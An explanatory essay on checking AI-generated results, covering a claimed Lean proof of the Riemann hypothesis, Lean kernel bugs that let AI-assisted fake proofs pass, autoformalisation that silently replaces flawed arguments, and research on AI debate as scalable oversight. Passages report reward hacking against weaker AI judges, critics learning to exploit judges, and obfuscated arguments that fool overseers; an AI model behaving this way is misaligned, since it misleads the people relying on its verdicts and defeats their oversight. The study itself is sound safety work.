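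On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes him as a serious number theorist, a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the same day that Alpöge had left out the written version because it took up more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. The real draft has about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge had also made the Lean code long on purpose and guessed that most of it was "unnecessary in the end", so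 its length is a poor guide to how complicated the argument has to be.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports the first day's checks, which Sutherland ran at MIT with the help of Claude Code. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorem relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two separately written checkers accepted the whole proof, one in under four minutes and the other in about 28. Another checker, working file by file, at first stopped on five files that exceeded its step limit, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof.

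The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the early reactions to the proof, which nobody claimed to have understood. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put this one last, behind a readable proof about fluid flow and another that was readable but incomplete. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that the proof would stand and that extracting its ideas would take years.

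The joint statement goes through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Buzzard wrote *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) for people who hear that a theorem must be correct because Lean has checked it. He thinks Lean code is an important signal, but that somebody has to run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

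### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that Lean accepts: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean compiles the statement because it is well formed, but would reject any attempt to prove it.

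This slip does little damage because it makes the statement impossible to prove. A slip that makes the statement weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a valid proof, which Lean will accept.

Anyone who knows both Lean and mathematics could spot the missing condition in Buzzard's two lines. Other statements depend on far more code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which does not yet have the necessary definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what Axiom's version of the theorem means. They include definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern,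 and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those carefully.

He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If a definition described the wrong group, a group that belongs on the list would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out a definition that was too broad, since a broader list makes the theorem easier to prove.

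The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, had started a discussion among Lean users on how to handle a proof like Alpöge's. One of them, Timothy Chow, pointed out that the statement of a well-known conjecture is considerably easier to check than that of some "random" lemma in a preprint. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had vetted. It takes two lines: for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input.

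### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October 2026 release contains many statements of the harder kind. Buzzard counts 722 papers, around 45 per cent of which, or about 325, came with some Lean code. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, so some theorems seem to have more than one paper. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine counts 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

For around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 per cent, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formal proofs. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the full conjecture. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but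 a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked a proof of the conjecture.

A missing certificate matters because some of the papers were wrong. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to believe that the papers with Lean code would fail the tests, but nobody has yet run the tests on many of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are harsher about the release as a whole. They found "astonishing and important mathematics" in it, but also many written results that differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways.

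### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means having the software work through every file in it, which is routine for a small project. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also opened the files in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on it.

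Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof, and they all produced the same export file. This file is a plain record of the proof that a checker can read without running any of Alpöge's code. It is more than 61 gigabytes, and Sutherland estimates that rechecking it needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Still, many more people can access a computer with that much memory than could referee a 60,000-page argument in number theory.

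### Does the code prove that statement?

A project can contain the right statement but a valid proof of something else, for instance because its code changes the meaning of a definition or assumes an extra axiom. This can happen by accident. In April 2025 a Lean user noticed that some of the proofs published with the AI model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. Because of a bug in an old version of Lean, a failed search command could fill the gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and give no warning. According to Rute's discussion, asking Lean to list the axioms would have exposed the problem.

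Lean's developers now offer a program called Comparator for checking submitted proofs. Someone trustworthy writes a short file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. According to Lean's documentation, the user then names the theorem and the axioms they permit, and Comparator checks whether the submitted project proves that statement using only those axioms.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote the statement in a file that imported only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect its meaning. Comparator and a second, independent program both confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

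### Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer.

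*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains why the disproof was worthless. Lean lets users define new types in terms of others, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts a nested definition like this into simpler ones. The conversion dropped any parameter that the definition's parts didn't use, so the kernel never checked what was in it. Someone could put an ill-formed expression there and derive a contradiction. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily.

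Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. Only code that passed the definition directly to the kernel could trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that users normally deal with would have caught the error. Comparator did not protect against such code, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes.

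Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed only a week before. The disproof exploited both bugs at once, so it passed a version of nanoda from before the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

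The episode led to a disagreement about whether second checkers are worth having. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's approach puts too much into the kernel. Lean has to store the whole proof so that a second program can recheck it, which takes a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case where a second program had caught an error that the kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura had examples from an OpenAI researcher, who had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for other mistakes in the official kernel. Nanoda caught every mistake that the AI found. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, but because these bugs were found by a deliberate search, they don't show how often a second checker would stop a false proof in normal use.

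More bugs turned up over the summer. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that let Lean accept a tiny fake proof of the theorem, and Lean's release notes (2026) list three soundness problems that the developers fixed in September. The Trail of Bits bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A successful compilation in that version would therefore have been weaker evidence on its own than it seemed, but the case for the proof also rests on the other checkers.

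One of them, con-leche, was only a few months old. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes creating it in response to the kernel bugs. Con-leche comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. According to de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. Anyone who relies on con-leche therefore still has to trust the official kernel on that one proof, but this is a much smaller risk than trusting it on every proof.

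A faulty compiler could also make a correct program run incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and to prove that the new version follows the same algorithm. The same compiler fault is very unlikely to affect both versions. Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did several programs that outsiders had written in different languages.

It is unclear how much of this protection anyone will need. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

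### The logic behind the kernel

A kernel without bugs would still only enforce its own rules, and those rules might lead to a contradiction. Hales traces this worry to 1901, when Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't. Modern set theory avoids this contradiction with axioms that do not allow such a set, and type theory avoids it by making it a grammatical error to write one down. Lean is based on type theory, while most mathematicians are used to set theory.

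Hales is reassured by a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate proofs between set theory and type theory. Translating from type theory into set theory requires an extra assumption, that "inaccessible" infinities exist. The usual axioms cannot prove that infinities this large exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) makes the connection more exact. It shows that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers can be proved under Lean's rules exactly when it can be proved in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible infinities.

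A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore be a contradiction in a system that set theorists have studied for decades without finding one. That is about as much assurance as mathematicians have for any of their foundations. But this assurance applies to the rules, and the July bug was a mistake in the program that implements them.

### A valid Lean proof beside a wrong written one

When all four of Buzzard's questions have good answers, the theorem is true. Many AI results, however, come with both a written proof and Lean code, and the code is often an AI's translation of the written proof, called an *autoformalisation*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a valid Lean proof is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

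Their simplest example is the claim that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The written proof uses the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> and the claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative for every *x* below 1. The original claim is still true, because the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 is not negative when *x* ≥ −1.

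Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong proof and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof using the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw the original proof with a note that Lean had checked it would have good reason to believe the claim, but not the argument given for it.

To translate a written proof into Lean, an AI proposes code and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the original. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by replacing it.

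The same paper reports mismatches in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow, pushed by a suitable force, can break down after a finite time. It published Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the results in its paper. One step, Lemma 8.6, takes a function *F* on a two-dimensional surface and reverses a certain kind of differentiation. OpenAI's paper bounds the size of the result's first *m* derivatives using the size of *F* and its first *m* + 4 derivatives, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

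The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. *F* is a sum of waves, and the lemma has to show that the waves in the result have a finite sum. Reversing the differentiation can multiply a wave of frequency *k* by about *k*, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by about *k*<sup>*m*</sup>. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/*k*<sup>*m*+4</sup>, which leaves terms of about 1/*k*<sup>3</sup>. In two dimensions these have a finite sum. The Lean proof instead uses terms of about 1/*k*<sup>4</sup>, which require one more derivative.

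A result that assumes more about *F* is weaker, so Lean has not certified the bound in the paper. This doesn't affect the main theorem, because the functions in the Lean version have derivatives of every order and the weaker bound was enough to complete the formal proof. It also doesn't show that the paper's bound is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. But a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere would have to check the written argument.

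In a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean version has a different formula and a substantially different argument for it. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of these places, it described the differences in just over three minutes, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

Avigad and colleagues, who are specialists in formal proof, see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The formal proof is therefore the main reason to believe the claim, but it doesn't support the explanation that people might hope to learn from.

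Autoformalisation can also get the statements wrong, which is worse. Hales lists a Meta project that translated a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean as one of the milestones of 2026. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had claimed success for 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, looked at a book on algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AIs, which evidently missed the same mistakes.

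### What the impossibility theorem implies

Bastounis and colleagues go further and prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook author takes a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *h* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*h* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)<sup>2</sup> = *r*<sup>2</sup> + 2*r* + 1.

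If *h* exists, this is school algebra. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, the remark refers to a number that does not exist. For example, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *n* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 always solve *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − *n* = 0. A careless translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Then *h* is 0, *r* is 1, and the statement reduces to 4 = 4, which Lean accepts.

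Translating faithfully would require determining whether *h* exists. The theorem is that when *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can do this for every such polynomial, even with access to a machine that solves the halting problem. With more elaborate definitions, the question becomes harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues sum this up by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

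The theorem rules out a system that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but a system that sometimes answers "I don't know" is still possible. It also doesn't show whether a particular text, such as OpenAI's paper, has a faithful translation or whether people can check one. Most mathematicians prove that a number exists before they use it, so the hard cases are unusual. A cautious translator could also avoid the problem by writing "if *h* exists, then …" in Lean, though that isn't strictly what the author wrote. The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in real code are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

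Alpöge's release avoids the problem for now, because there is no published written proof for the Lean code to differ from. Mathematicians who want to learn from it will have to translate the Lean code into ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation needs the same checks, since an AI can misdescribe a formal proof as easily as it can replace a written proof with a different one. Any readable account of why the Riemann hypothesis is true, including Alpöge's own 60,000-page draft, would therefore have no certificate at first.

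## Arguments too long for one person: dividing the work and debate between AI systems

At 20 pages a day, one person would need more than eight years to read the 60,000-page draft on the Riemann hypothesis. A thousand people could read it in three days if each took 60 pages. AI systems could also search it for mistakes and show a person only the passage they disagree about. Either way, no person reads the whole argument, so somebody has to work out what the verdicts on its parts imply about the whole.

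### Checking an argument in parts

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and readers have checked each one well enough to make it 99.9 per cent likely to be right. If errors in different steps are unrelated, the chance that every step is right is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The argument therefore probably contains a mistake, even if every reader reports that their pages look sound. For 99 per cent confidence in the whole argument, the chance of an error in each step can be at most about 1 in 100,000. A claim can still be true when its proof contains a mistake, as with Kempe's proof, but the mistake can leave it without support.

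Readers who divide the work can also miss mistakes in how their parts fit together. Someone checking chapter 9 may rely on a theorem from chapter 2 without noticing that the two chapters use the same term differently. A proof assistant would catch this in a formal proof, but arguments in ordinary language have no such safeguard.

Mathematicians who accept a long paper on trust, as Fortnow has done, usually know something about its author. Carlsmith points out that people evaluating a colleague's research may have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, and that such evidence can be harder to get about an AI. More then depends on checking the steps. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to supervise AI agents, the evidence that checking steps works comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where people can often verify a step on its own. Open-ended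 work often has no steps that can be verified separately.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find where a person should look. Two systems answer the same question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

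Counting primes, an example from Irving and colleagues, shows how this saves work on a long calculation. Suppose one system, the proposer, reports that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge doesn't know the right total and doesn't want to test 1,024 numbers. The proposer has to split its total between the two halves of the range, and reports 97 primes up to 512 and 76 above it. The judge checks that these add up to 173. The other system, the challenger, then says the error is in the upper half, which contains only 75 primes.

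The proposer now has to split its count of 76 in the same way. Ten halvings reduce the disputed range from 1,024 numbers to one, and the proposer might be left claiming that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides 1,001 by 7, gets exactly 143, and declares the challenger the winner. A dispute over a million steps would take 20 halvings.

For a written proof thousands of pages long, the challenger has to name the first mistake, say a lemma on page 1,729, so it can't simply object to one statement after another. The systems then argue about that lemma until they disagree over a single inference that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. The judge may have to check an inference full of words they don't understand, and a hidden flaw could get past both the judge and the other system.

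The judge also learns very little about the rest of the argument. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate between AI systems, hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, a human will have fully understood why it is correct. The judge in the prime-counting game understands why 1,001 isn't prime, but doesn't know how many primes there are. If the proposer wins, the judge has to assume that a good challenger would have found any mistake.

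### What debate can settle in theory

In an *interactive proof*, the checker can ask questions and base each one on earlier answers, whereas a certificate is fixed. Debate is an interactive proof in which two systems compete to convince the checker.

Irving and colleagues showed that debate between ideal players can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains everything in NP and, most experts believe, much more. One question in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A full winning strategy would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves, which is far too much to read. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge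 only has to know the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows a quick procedure without mistakes. The halving method also requires that no step involve chance. In a simulation with random events, every step can look plausible even though the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges.

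The judge's time is a smaller obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which one system writes out a whole calculation and the other points to one operation it says is wrong. If the calculation has *s* simple operations, the judge needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. For 1,024 operations that is 13 bits, ten to identify the disputed operation and three for its two inputs and its output. But this result also assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't show that a real challenger could find the mistake.

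### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that a debater on the wrong side could give an argument with a fatal error that the challenger often couldn't locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose prime factors are unknown. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a system claims that it is prime, and splits this into the claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above *X*. The challenger knows that at least one of these is false. But a challenger that could reliably identify a false claim at every stage would in effect be factoring the number, which is impractical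 at this size, so the challenger can only guess.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could see that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test. The challenger's silence would therefore be weak evidence. They had more trouble with ordinary physics questions, including one about an iceberg and one about a train on a circular track. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that the judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

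Even honest arguments on these questions were long. Two had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The widest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent confidence. If 30 independent steps are each 96 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 29 per cent. A judge who can't distinguish 96 from 100 per cent therefore can't tell whether such an argument is almost certainly sound or probably flawed.

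Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate when the argument is either small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw or so robust that only many flaws could overturn it. They believe many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

They also note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from the reasoning that led it to the answer. Experts often know things from long experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson can follow. So winning a debate is some evidence for a claim, but it doesn't show that the system believes the claim because of the argument it gave.

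### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest system can always win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written out this way can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own calculation is short.

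*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the challenger's job. One system, the *prover*, breaks its claim into a few subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. It breaks that subclaim up in turn, and the process repeats until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

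The prover gets a small opening reward for agreeing with the estimator about the original claim. Its only other reward comes from correctly predicting whether the estimator's estimates are too high or too low. In the early rounds, the protocol checks whether the estimate for a claim fits the estimates for its subclaims. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the human's judgement.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify the false one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still rate the original claim as false. The subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate for it is wrong by only a tenth. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The prover gains very little because it can't show that any of the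 estimates is unreasonable.

An honest prover with a true claim is sure to win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

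For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error in each can be enough to make the whole claim certainly false.

The size of ρ determines how much work the method saves. With *d* rounds, developers need on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates before training gets a useful signal. If they split a chain of 1,000 necessary steps into ten parts in each of three rounds, they need about 10<sup>3</sup>, or 1,000, debates, which is no fewer than the number of steps. If ρ were 4, they would need about 64.

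The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is too unstable, but false arguments still lose on average. This makes it more promising for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence than for long proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the new protocol for the rest.

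Their guarantee also applies only to the average over many questions, so it can't certify the answer to one famous conjecture. It assumes the human's final judgements are correct. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no usable way to build one, because its construction needs the true answers. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of the present authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

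### Experiments with human judges

In the first debate experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge instead of a person. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it got 59.4 per cent right when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. Later successes also came mostly from tests in which the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't, such as a passage of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that without such hidden information, debate did no significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly.

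*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Participants judged each claim before and after three rounds of discussion with AI advisers. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The researchers scored the judgements against answers that experts had established from scientific papers.

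In 448 debate sessions, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while in 448 sessions with a single adviser it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Despite this small overall change, when participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3 per cent were still right at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a single adviser is also the usual arrangement outside the laboratory, where people typically review one model's answer.

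Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, namely scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They collected 507 judgements in five versions of the experiment, and each participant saw only one debate or discussion. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

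In both experiments, participants did better with debate than with a single adviser, but debate did not make them reliable. After a debate, they were wrong about 30 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 42 per cent in the second. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have made them wrong about half the time.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

Developers can't ask people to judge every answer during training, so many experiments use a weaker AI as the judge. The results vary widely. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

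Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They asked weaker models to judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using tasks where a program could mark the solutions. In some runs, before the judge decided, a second copy of the stronger model said whether it agreed with the solution and why. This critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's word instead of testing its objections.

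Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the theory. Like the bug reports Leike describes, a good objection gives the judge something they can check without solving the whole problem. The first critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used such verdicts to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker Gemini model, and the training did not use the correct answers. Without a critic, the model increasingly produced wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the correct answers.

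Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques to get this result. Without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem. They think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a model could win with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) proposes using solutions with known errors to test whether debaters point to real flaws or merely persuade the judge.

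### Questions without known answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. The judges didn't have the answers, and neither did the model that Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic. So it is reasonable to expect that a critic will also help with new questions, as long as it can find a flaw that the judge can confirm.

The accuracy figures are a poorer guide to how well debate would work on new results. A question usually has a known answer because somebody has already found the decisive evidence, such as a scientific paper about a COVID-19 claim or an input that makes a program fail. Tests built from such questions probably contain few obfuscated arguments, the cases where debate is most likely to fail. New results may involve many more. Before Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's proof, even an honest challenger might only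 have been able to say that the proof could contain a mistake somewhere.

In both experiments with human judges, one debater always defended the right answer. When the question is open, both debaters may be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same model and share its errors. Models may also have seen the answer to an old question in their training data, which makes the right side easier to defend. Researchers could avoid that problem by using unpublished results, as Penadés did with Co-Scientist, but somebody would already have found the decisive evidence.

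Debate also can't supply a fact that nobody has observed. Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the result. Similarly, a debate about a biological mechanism may narrow to a disagreement over what one protein does inside a cell. If nobody has measured that, the judge has to wait for an experiment.

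## Explanations of the natural world: prediction, experiment and rival accounts

Even if researchers run that experiment and the protein behaves as one of the debaters predicted, the mechanism behind the prediction could be wrong, because a different mechanism might have produced the same behaviour. A formal proof would remove this kind of doubt in mathematics, but explanations of the natural world cannot be formally proved.

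A proof assistant checks each step of a proof against axioms that mathematicians accept. Explanations of nature can't be checked this way, mainly because scientists have no agreed axioms for nature, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Even quantum mechanics and the accepted theory of gravity contradict each other. A program can check that a formula follows from certain physical laws, but not that the laws are true.

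Researchers test an explanation by working out what they should observe if it is right, and then looking for it. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but success does not rule out rival explanations that predict the same result.

Even a failed prediction can be hard to interpret. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

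An apparent confirmation can also mislead. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed one of Einstein's predictions about how gravity affects light. According to Cornelio and colleagues, both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed.

### Underdetermination

Evidence *underdetermines* an explanation when it is not enough to settle what people should believe. The encyclopedia's simplest example is a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. Similarly, if children who play violent video games are more aggressive, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

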